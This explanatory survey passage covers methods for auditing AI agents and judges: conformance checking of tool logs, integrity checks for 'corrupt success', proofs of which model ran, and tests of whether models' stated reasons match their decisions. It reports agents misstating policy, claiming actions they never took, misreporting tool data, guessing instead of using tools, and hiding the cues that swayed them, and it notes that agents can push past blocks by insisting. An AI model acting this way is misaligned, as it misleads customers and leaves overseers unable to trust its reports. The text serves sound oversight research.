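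An auditor should find out whether the model writes the log entries itself. If the company gives the checker a tool for logging its own checks, the resulting file would look like a system record but would only be the model's own account with timestamps.

### Conformance checking

*Process mining* uses the event logs kept by organisations' information systems to study how those organisations work. A purchasing system, for instance, records when each order was placed, approved and paid. *Conformance checking* compares such a log with the prescribed workflow and reports where they differ, for example where an order was paid before it was approved.

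Elkoussy and Perez adapt this method to agents. They build on DECLARE, a 2007 framework that describes a workflow by the constraints a run must satisfy rather than by listing every permitted route. This suits the expense checker, which can open the receipt and the claim form in either order but must look up the approval before deciding.

AgentLTL states its constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for the order of events. Two of its operators are G, "at every point from here on", and F, "now or at some later point". The rule that every search is followed by a citation becomes

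G(search → F cite)

If the rule is that a citation must follow every search, a log that reads "search, open, cite, search, answer" breaks it, because no citation follows the second search. A log without any searches satisfies the rule, because it has no search that needs a citation. A company that wants the agent to search must therefore add a rule that requires a search.

A rule can also apply to each of several items in the log. If a rule requires the checker to open every attachment, the program takes the list of attachments from an earlier tool result and looks for a matching call for each one.

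Each rule κ has a weight w, and the compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the company gives its expense checker three rules:

| Rule | Formal version | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the approval before deciding | Before(lookup, decide) | 5 |
| Decide exactly once | CalledN(decide, 1, =) | 3 |
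| Notify the employee after deciding | G(decide → F notify) | 2 |

The log for the hotel claim shows open, decide, notify. The checker broke the first rule and followed the other two, so it scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If it had looked up the approval but never notified the employee, it would have scored 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The score needs no judge model, and the same log and rules always give the same number. But the score depends heavily on the weights, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. With weights of 1, 3 and 6, the run without the lookup would score 0.9. An auditor should therefore report both the score and which rules the agent broke.

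### Which rules can stop a run

Software can also test the rules during a run, before it executes each call. It can block a call only if the call would break a rule in a way that no later event could repair. For example, if the checker tries to decide without an earlier lookup, the software can refuse the call and tell the model why, because a later lookup would not correct the order.

By contrast, the software can detect a missing notification only when the run ends, because the checker might still send it before then. The company could make this rule enforceable by adding a deadline, such as notification within two steps of the decision. A second decision immediately breaks the rule about deciding exactly once, but a missing decision breaks it only when the run ends.

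### Testing agents on known workflows

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve workflow templates with loops, branches and lists. In one template, the model fetches a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and passes all the results to a third. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have uninformative names such as "tool_a".

The prompt sets out the full procedure. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives the answer and the rules from that run. A correct run takes 2 to 50 calls. Each model attempted 360 runs under each of three conditions.

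In the first condition, the model worked without interference. Under "block-and-warn", if a call broke a rule, the software blocked it and sent a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the software ended the run after the model repeatedly broke the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers, unaided | Order checks passed, unaided | Compliance, unaided | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
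|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.989 | 0.622 | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.433 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.828 | 0.450 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.508 | 0.292 | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.944 | 0.153 | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.325 | 0.111 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.556 | 0.119 | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

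Correct answers were a poor indicator of whether a model had followed its procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the full order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures more closely but got fewer than half of the answers right.

Every model did worst at following the required order, partly because models sent calls together when the procedure required them one at a time. That probably did little harm here, because the arithmetic tools return the same results in any order. The rules also come from a single correct run, so they can penalise a harmless rearrangement. In a real workflow, an auditor would want to distinguish such cases from a payment made before it was approved.

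Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block lowered it for three, because a model can't recover from a mistake once the run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a real transaction could leave the company's systems in an inconsistent state.

They then used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On two kinds of workflow absent from its training, its compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. This reward scored recorded calls, which are harder to fake than the mentions of the plan that ReFIne's reward counted. Compliance made up only half of the reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to the correct run, so the gains cannot be credited to the compliance score alone.

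### Right answers from memory

An agent may also have the right tools but answer without using them properly. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. The models could list directories and read files, and the rule required every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in a tool result.

With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-31B 48.8%, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule. The models had probably seen much of this code in training and were guessing, as an expense checker does when it assumes the manager's approval. Across all three models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular, although the projects also differed in size and complexity.

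The rule is strict because a single unmatched name fails the whole answer. Even so, a judge model that read the full logs found fewer supported answers (6.4%) than the rule did (20.9%). Refusals also pass the rule, because they contain no names to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the apparent improvement in the two larger models came from refusals.

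### Corrupt success

Customer-service benchmarks usually score an agent by its result, such as whether the right booking is in the database at the end. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right result through a violation. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, makes four integrity checks. Each compares two things that the environment or the agent produced:

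- *Policy compliance* compares the agent's actions with the company's policy. Mistral-Large-3 changed a passenger's destination from one New York airport to another, which the policy forbids.
- *Policy faithfulness* compares what the agent tells the customer about the policy with the policy itself. Kimi-K2-Thinking described a 48-hour free cancellation window that did not exist.
- *Execution consistency* compares the actions the agent claims with the recorded calls. GPT-5 sometimes agreed to transfer a customer and then never made the call.
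- *Data faithfulness* compares the facts the agent reports with the tool results. Mistral-Large-3 quoted a total of $282 when the results implied $542.

Cao and colleagues ran these three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer. They counted a success as clean only if it passed all four checks and two more, on whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

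| Agent and domain | Benchmark success rate | Clean success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but did worse on clean successes. No agent completed more than 24% of the tasks in either domain cleanly in all four attempts.

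"Corrupt" covers a wide range of faults here. In the airline successes that Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand, false statements about policy made up 26–48% of the errors, depending on the agent, while mismatches between claimed and recorded actions made up 2–19%. So the agents had often taken an acceptable action but described it wrongly. A customer would still have reason to complain, but this fault is different from the skipped lookup in the expense example.

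A recorded lookup doesn't show that the model used the result. In one case, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark gave the run full marks because GPT-5 had made the required lookup and changed nothing in the database. A conformance rule that required the lookup would also have passed the run. The data check caught the error by comparing the lookup result with the summary.

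### How far to trust the judge and the benchmark

GPT-5 was also the judge. For each run, it received the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where any violation occurred. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen judgments by hand and confirmed 134. They also compared the judge's reports of two kinds of forbidden or needless action with the list of actions each task required, which confirmed about 90% of those reports. They reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes and agreed with the judge on 94–95% for each agent.

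These checks mostly measure how often a reported violation was real, and give much less information about violations the judge missed. That matters for the comparison between agents, because GPT-5 judged its own runs and came out best. If it tended to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its 27% would be too low, and reviewing only the flagged cases would not reveal this.

The review also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel her ticket. GPT-5 refused because the policy did not allow it, then offered her a new flight for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message included the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight. GPT-5 received full marks because the database had not changed, and would have scored zero if it had made the booking.

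That task's author had not foreseen a new booking. The written criteria prohibited only changes to the original reservation, but a separate database check penalised any change. An auditor who compares an agent with a reference run needs to check whether the reference includes every legitimate way to complete the task.

### What counts as a violation

Published rates of hidden violations vary partly because researchers apply different rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and other model calls to judge each run against those rules. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its steps.

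Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. The most common breach was sending text to the customer and making a tool call in the same message, which the instructions prohibited but which often does no harm. The same method found that o4-mini had skipped a required identity check seven times. A single percentage counts both kinds of breach equally, though a company would take the skipped identity checks much more seriously.

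AgentPex costs only about two cents per run because nobody has to write the rules by hand, but there is little evidence that it is accurate. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 flagged runs and found no false alarms, but one of ten sampled rules was missing a condition from the original instructions. A rule that omits an exception can flag violations that never happened.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) took more care over the rules for one domain. Two of them independently worked through τ²-bench's telecom policy and wrote down the required order of steps, including identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, and checking that the fix worked. They called a run *process-valid* if it reached the right result and passed every applicable check.

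Without guidance, 17.5% of GPT 5.4's 160 runs were process-valid, meaning they succeeded and passed every check. Only 35.4% of its successful runs passed every check. With PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks calls just before they change a customer's account, 13.1% of runs were process-valid, seven fewer runs than without guidance.

PolicyGuard acts too late for procedures like telecom troubleshooting, where an agent can go wrong by giving the customer an instruction before diagnosing the fault, even if no account change follows. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker must intervene before each point where the agent could first depart from the procedure to keep every run valid.

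PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply to the customer, a second model finds the first step the agent has not completed and prompts the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the current position in the graph. PolicyGuide raised the process-valid rate to 56.2%.

Giving the agent the same graph in its instructions worked much less well. On telecom tasks that required a change, the agent solved 5.3% in all four attempts with or without the graph in its instructions, and 68.4% with PolicyGuide. But the second model can misjudge whether a step is complete, and an agent can get past its blocks by insisting, so the remaining failures need a separate audit.

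### Taking the rule out of the model

A company does not need to rely on the model to apply the rule for the final decision, because ordinary code can compute C from the fields.

Somov and colleagues tested a version of this with eight models on their four tasks. Each model still wrote the fields but then had to pass them to a tool that computed the output. The researchers edited the fields and checked whether the tool call contained the new values. With the tool, the gap between F_ID and the stricter F_Strong fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task.

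The exceptions were mainly small models that struggled to copy the fields into a valid call. On chemistry grading, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, compared with at most 0.02 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of computing C in text. That is plausible for adding up rubric scores. But on the program-tracing task, they interpret a similar drop in the gap as evidence that capable models had been ignoring the trace and working out the answer from the program itself. The tool prevents both failures, so we cannot tell from the smaller gap which failure caused the original one.

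To pass the experiment, a model also had to do little more than copy the values it was given, and the tool did the rest. The result therefore supports a piece of engineering advice more than a conclusion about how the models reason. If code read the fields directly, the model would not even have to copy them, and y = C(m) would hold for every claim and every combination of field values because the model would no longer write y.

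The model still writes m. Suppose it tends to favour a familiar hotel chain, and a bill from that chain lacks the manager's approval. It can no longer enter "no" and approve the bill anyway, but it can falsely enter "yes". To block a bill it disfavours, it needs only one false "no". The tool experiment does not test for this, because it starts from whatever fields the model has. An auditor has to check whether this happens, and rejections that rest on a single "no" are a good place to start.

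Moving the rule into code makes such behaviour easier to catch, because the model must now enter a false value in a field to approve a claim improperly, and the auditor can check that value against the claim or the finance system. Better still, the code can query the finance system and fill in that field itself. It can also calculate the number of days since the stay and compare the amount with the limit, so the model does little besides read the receipt.

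This works less well for a rubric item such as "explains why the reaction slows down". No database holds the right value, so a model that has already chosen a grade can mark the item to match it.

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes this division of labour further in a narrow area of mathematics. The model chooses operations from a fixed list, an exact calculator carries out each one, and a compiler writes the formal proof from the recorded operations. A model with only 135 million parameters solved 191 of 218 problems this way, while a model that had to write the whole proof as text solved none. Because the system executes the recorded operations, the record accurately shows how it built the proof, but not why the model chose each operation.

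### Proving which model ran

If the expense checker runs on a vendor's servers, the company also has to trust the vendor not to substitute a cheaper model for the agreed one or add hidden instructions. A cryptographic *proof of inference* addresses this problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a model with particular weights produced a particular sequence of tokens from a particular prompt.

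A cryptographic proof of inference starts with a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights that the vendor publishes in advance. In practice, nobody can find different weights with the same fingerprint. The vendor then runs the model, commits to the intermediate values of the computation, and proves that these values satisfy the equations for every layer. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the computation.

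Much of the saving comes from a method called *sumcheck*. Suppose the vendor claims that a polynomial g, summed over all 2ⁿ combinations of n binary variables, equals c. Checking this directly would take 2ⁿ evaluations. In sumcheck, the vendor sends a short polynomial for one variable at a time, and the verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random number. After n rounds, a single value of g remains to be checked. If each variable has degree at most d and the verifier draws from a field F, a false claim survives with probability at most

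n · d / |F|

With n = 30, d = 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, this is about 90/2¹²⁴. Solberg replaces the verifier's messages with numbers computed from a hash of the vendor's messages, so the vendor can produce the proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. The bound for the complete protocol is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

The model has to compute exactly the same thing every time it runs on the same input. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and its results can change with the hardware routine or the number of requests processed together. Sable therefore runs an integer version of the model with every rounding step fixed. The integer and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text, so the company would have to test the integer version as a separate model.

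Proving a 4,096-token sequence with that model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof was about 135 MiB, and a single processor core checked it in 19 seconds. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each proof reveals some of the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic developed around the same time, which hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

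For the hotel claim, a valid Sable proof would establish that the committed model received exactly this prompt and wrote exactly these fields and this decision. The company needs the full prompt, because a proof for a prompt with hidden instructions would prove a different statement. It also needs to get the fingerprint from someone other than the vendor. The proof covers random sampling by using a seed that depends on a number the client supplies, which makes it harder for a vendor to run the model repeatedly and keep the result it prefers.

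The proof does not establish why the model wrote "approve". If the weights respond to the hotel chain's name, that response is part of the computation, and the proof verifies just as it would for a model that used the four fields. The proof also does not cover anything outside the model. If the prompt includes a result from the finance system, the proof treats that result as input, and the auditor still needs the finance system's log to confirm that it is genuine.

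### Procedural regularity

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed *procedural regularity* as a standard for automated decisions, which requires an authority to fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect and to apply that same rule in every case. The paper showed how commitments and cryptographic proofs could demonstrate that an authority had met this standard without publishing the rule.

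Their proposal fits the expense company's function C well. C is a short program, so the company can commit to it before the first claim arrives and later prove that C computed every decision from the recorded fields. A language model's weights can meet the same standard in a formal sense, since the vendor can fix them in advance and use them for every claim. But committing to the weights does not bind the model to the four-field checklist, which is the rule the company announced. A checker that favours one hotel chain for every employee, using the same weights throughout, would pass a test of regularity while breaking that rule.

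## Comparing the stated rule with the pattern of many decisions

A preference for one hotel chain may not show in any single record, but it changes which claims the checker approves. An auditor can look for it by collecting many decisions on varied claims, working out which facts affected the decisions, and comparing those facts with the stated rule.

The expense checker suits this method because its rule depends on only four facts. The auditor writes two test claims for each of the 16 combinations of these facts, one with a bill from the familiar hotel chain and one from another hotel. The company's rule approves 2 of these 32 claims, one for each hotel. A checker that goes by the chain's name approves all 16 of the familiar chain's bills and nothing else. It would depart from the rule on 16 of the 32 claims, so even a short test would expose it. The auditor should run each claim several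 times, because the decision can vary between runs.

The company's own file of past claims would be a weaker test. Suppose the familiar chain charges less than $200 and always issues a proper receipt, so its bills nearly always satisfy the rule. The rule and the chain's name then predict almost the same decisions. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that when factors are correlated, the usual measures of their importance often disagree. It recommends the raw regression weight (the expected change in a rating when one factor changes by one unit) because that weight does not depend on how the factors are correlated. But an auditor can estimate the weight only from claims in which one factor varies without the other, and the file may hold very few. The 32 test claims avoid this problem because each hotel appears with every combination of facts.

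A perfect result on those claims would show that the decisions follow the company's four criteria, but not that they depend on the written fields, because this method varies the claim without editing the trace.

### Studies of human judgment

Psychologists developed this method to study people. They show someone many cases described by the same factors, fit a regression to the judgments, and compare the fitted weights with the ones the person reports. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people's reports about what influenced them are often wrong. When they laid out four identical pairs of stockings, shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. In an experiment they describe by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job application that varied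 in five ways, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants' reports of how these facts had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. In both cases, observers who had only a summary of the facts guessed the effects about as accurately as participants reported them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that their review was selective and that the comparison with observers was confounded.

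### Which attribute decided the choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied the method to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In every problem, the model chose between two options described by four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the model always faced a trade-off. In one set of problems, the options were drugs and the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to pick the drug that would give the best patient outcome over five years, then name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni repeated each problem with the attributes in a different order and with the labels A and B swapped, and sampled three answers to each version.

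They used 400 problems to fit a logistic regression for each model and theme, and 100 others to test it. With p for the probability of choosing option A, the fitted model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

Here d_f is the difference between A and B on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The constant β₀ captures any general leaning towards the option labelled A. Each attribute contributes β_f · d_f to a particular choice. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver.

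For example, take these two drugs, with invented weights and β₀ = 0:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | low | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Safety | medium | low | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | low | medium | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Durability | medium | medium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.4, which gives drug A a probability of about 92%. Suppose the model chooses A and names safety. Safety has the largest weight, so a one-step difference in safety affects the choice more than a one-step difference in anything else. But the drugs differ by two steps on efficacy, so efficacy contributed slightly more to this choice, and Freedman and Toni would count the answer as a mismatch.

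Across the three main themes, the fitted models predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight was 11% less accurate, so the fitted weights captured information about how the language models chose. The attribute a language model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0% of cases, ranging from 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy choices to 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software choices. Freedman and Toni also asked each language model, in a fresh prompt, to score how decisive every attribute was. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver in 61.3% of cases, barely an improvement.

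The 61% match rate understates the accuracy of the models' reports. Freedman and Toni took the driver from the choice the regression predicted, even when the model chose the other option. In those cases, about a fifth of the total, the driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that gives a reason for its real choice cannot match it. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, their match rate in the remaining cases was about 61.0/80.4 = 76%.

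Many of the other mismatches were close calls like the drug example. In a separate analysis, Freedman and Toni identified the driver from the model's actual choice and sorted the cases by how far the largest contribution exceeded the next. The model named a different attribute in 42.0% of the closest quarter of cases and 11.0% of the clearest quarter. The mismatches in the clearest quarter should matter more to an auditor, because naming one of two nearly equal reasons is a small fault.

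When the attribute a model named differed from the one the regression inferred, Freedman and Toni removed each from the problem in turn to see which mattered more. Across 314 such cases from three combinations of model and theme, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time across reorderings and repeated samples. But this instability affects both figures, so the difference between them is still good evidence that the regression usually identified the more influential attribute.

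### When the fitted model is wrong

A regression can predict decisions well without resembling the process that produced them. In *Noise and SJT*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) note that hundreds of studies have produced useful models of people's decisions, but that these models may not match people's mental operations. Suppose the expense checker enforces the $200 limit for junior staff but ignores it for senior staff. A regression that adds up a separate weight for each factor would give the limit one moderate weight for everybody. It might still predict most decisions, but the auditor would not learn about the exception. A term that combines the limit and seniority would reveal it, if the auditor thought to add one.

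The same mistake seems to have distorted early research on people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so. Others used simpler methods, such as judging by a single attribute. When Morris and colleagues modelled each person's choices using that person's own method, the reported and fitted weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also met Nisbett and Wilson's standard by describing their choices more accurately than observers who had seen those choices.

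Freedman and Toni got much the same results with two other kinds of fitted model, which makes it less likely that their findings depend on the form of the regression. They also fitted each language model's decisions separately, a sensible precaution because *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* finds that differences in people's strategies affect which attributes appear important in pooled data. A company that replaces the model behind its expense checker should likewise analyze the old and new models' decisions separately.

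When the input is prose, the auditor must also decide which factors to measure. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) automates this step. Its method finds concepts in the text and infers a graph of how they affect one another and the model's prediction. Since nobody knows the true graph, the paper judges the inferred graph by how well it predicts and how stable it is. A graph could do well on both measures and still misdescribe how the model decides.

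### Models with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using weights the researchers already knew, much as other researchers plant whole procedures in models to test audit methods. They invented 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

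After training, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make new choices and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely adopted the planted preferences. In separate prompts, the models considered similar choices but reported only how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The prompts contained none of the models' own choices, so the models could not have inferred the weights from them.

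Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The original models, which had never learned these preferences, also answered the questions. Their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the trained models used. The original models are comparable to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, and their low correlations show that general knowledge was not enough to guess the weights. The comparison did not test whether the original models could describe their own preferences, because it used the trained models' weights.

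Plunkett and colleagues tested that ability on 100 new characters for whom they had planted no preferences. The models had to rely on their existing assumptions about, for example, what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 for the two models before they practiced reporting, and at 0.71 and 0.70 afterwards. Common sense may account for part of this accuracy, since the models' assumptions probably resemble what most people would guess. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examine their own workings at all, because training a model to choose by certain weights might also teach it to report them.

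These correlations are compatible with Freedman and Toni's 61%, because the two studies measured different abilities. Plunkett and colleagues asked how much each attribute counts in general. Freedman and Toni asked which attribute most influenced a single choice, which depends on the differences between the options as well as on the weights. In the drug example, a model could report all four weights correctly and still name the wrong attribute by picking the one with the largest weight.

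A model's reports can also correlate well with the true weights if it only knows whether each attribute counts for or against an option. Suppose the weights range evenly from −100 to 100, and a model reports +50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one. Its reports would correlate with the true weights at about 0.87, but they would not show which attribute mattered most. Freedman and Toni's test did not have this problem, because a higher level was always better. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can rank its reasons should check the ranking directly.

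### From many decisions to one

An employee whose claim the company refused wants to know whether the checker followed its rule on that claim. A pattern across thousands of other claims does not answer that question. Freedman and Toni's regressions got about one choice in five wrong, and even a checker that follows its rule on 98% of test claims may have broken it on this one.

The auditor can get closer to explaining a single decision by changing one fact in the claim. For the $180 hotel bill, the auditor could replace the chain's name with another hotel's and run each version 20 times. If the checker approves the original every time but the altered version only three times, the name matters for this claim. Because the original decision was a single run, this comparison still shows only how the checker tends to treat the claim, not why it made that decision.

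*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* tests the explanations that models give for their answers to questions about images. The method edits the parts of the image that an explanation cites and checks whether the answer and the explanation change. Tests on 120 examples found substantial gaps between what explanations cited and what affected the answers.

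The cited reason for a decision may be true even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose an expense claim lacks both a receipt and the manager's approval, and the checker rejects it, citing the missing receipt. Adding the receipt will not change the decision, because the rule still requires rejecting a claim without approval. The auditor would need to add the approval, then compare the decisions with and without the receipt.

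### Changing what should not matter

A stated rule also implies that some facts should make no difference. An auditor can test this without fitting a regression, by changing those facts and seeing whether the decision stays the same.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* applies this idea to causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model first reports a graph for a task, such as predicting whether a borrower will default. Later prompts ask for predictions without showing the graph, and the audit changes facts that the graph implies are irrelevant. The audit also checks whether the model uses information that becomes available only after the outcome, such as a record that the lender called in debt collectors. That record would make the prediction more accurate, but no lender could have it when deciding whether to lend.

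In tests on admissions and loan decisions, the graphs that models reported often implied clear commitments, which the models' predictions frequently violated. Random variation between runs and instability in the reported graphs did not fully explain the violations. Reminding the models of their graphs did not ensure compliance.

Whether an auditor should call a fact irrelevant depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from income to both repayment and car ownership, but none from car ownership to repayment. If the prompt leaves out the borrower's income, a model can reasonably use car ownership as a clue to it. The graph implies that car ownership should make no difference only when the prompt gives the income.

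Showing that a model follows its graph does not show that the graph is good. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, which discusses similar audits, points out that a model may consistently follow a biased or false graph. People can then criticise the graph and ask for a better one, but correcting it achieves nothing if the model's decisions do not follow it.

Models do sometimes act in line with what they report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts for coding tasks that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. The design made agreement fairly easy to achieve, because the model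 gave its estimate alongside its decision, whereas the graph audit used fresh prompts, and because Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were testing.

### Reversing the numbers in a rubric

The numbers on a grading scale are only labels for the descriptions beside them. If "excellent" is scored as 5 on one rubric and 1 on another, a judge who follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict with either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven models on five sets of grading tasks by reversing only the numbering and keeping the criteria and the answers the same.

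To compare the two scores, they converted the reversed one back:

converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

On a five-point scale, a judge that gives an answer 4 under the normal rubric should give it 2 under the reversed one, because subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale. If the judge gives 4 again, the converted score is 2, so the same answer is rated good under one rubric and poor under the other.

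Some models give different scores even when nothing changes. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal rubric twice and measured how often those runs agreed. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed runs, which leaves the disagreement that reversal added. On one set of summaries, three of the judges compared as follows:

| Judge | Agreement between two normal runs | Agreement between normal and reversed | Disagreement added by reversal |
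|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Gemma and gpt-5.4 look equally robust if the auditor compares only the normal and reversed scores. But Gemma nearly always repeated its scores when the rubric stayed the same, so most of its changes came from the numbering, while most of gpt-5.4's changes came from ordinary variation.

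Reversal increased disagreement by more than 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and task, and the increase was statistically significant in 25 of these. On the summaries, six of the seven judges changed their scores least for consistency with the source and most for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a criterion is more robust when the judge can check it against a text, though they note exceptions elsewhere.

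Kim and colleagues tested whether gpt-4o-mini scored the summaries differently on a reversed scale because it made random slips on an unfamiliar scale. Such slips would also make its reversed runs disagree with each other, but those runs agreed 87% of the time, nearly as often as its normal runs. The model applied the reversed scale consistently, but differently from the normal one. This does not show which direction gives better scores.

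Their remedy is to score each answer in both directions and average the results. On the two sets of tasks with graded human ratings, this brought the scores closer to the ratings in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by small amounts. Averaging two runs tends to reduce random error anyway, so the improvement is not proof that the errors in the two directions cancel out. The method also requires twice as many scoring runs.

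### Hidden cues

The auditor can also add a cue that should not affect the decision and check whether the model reports using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this kind of test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023). That paper added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) extended the test to reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

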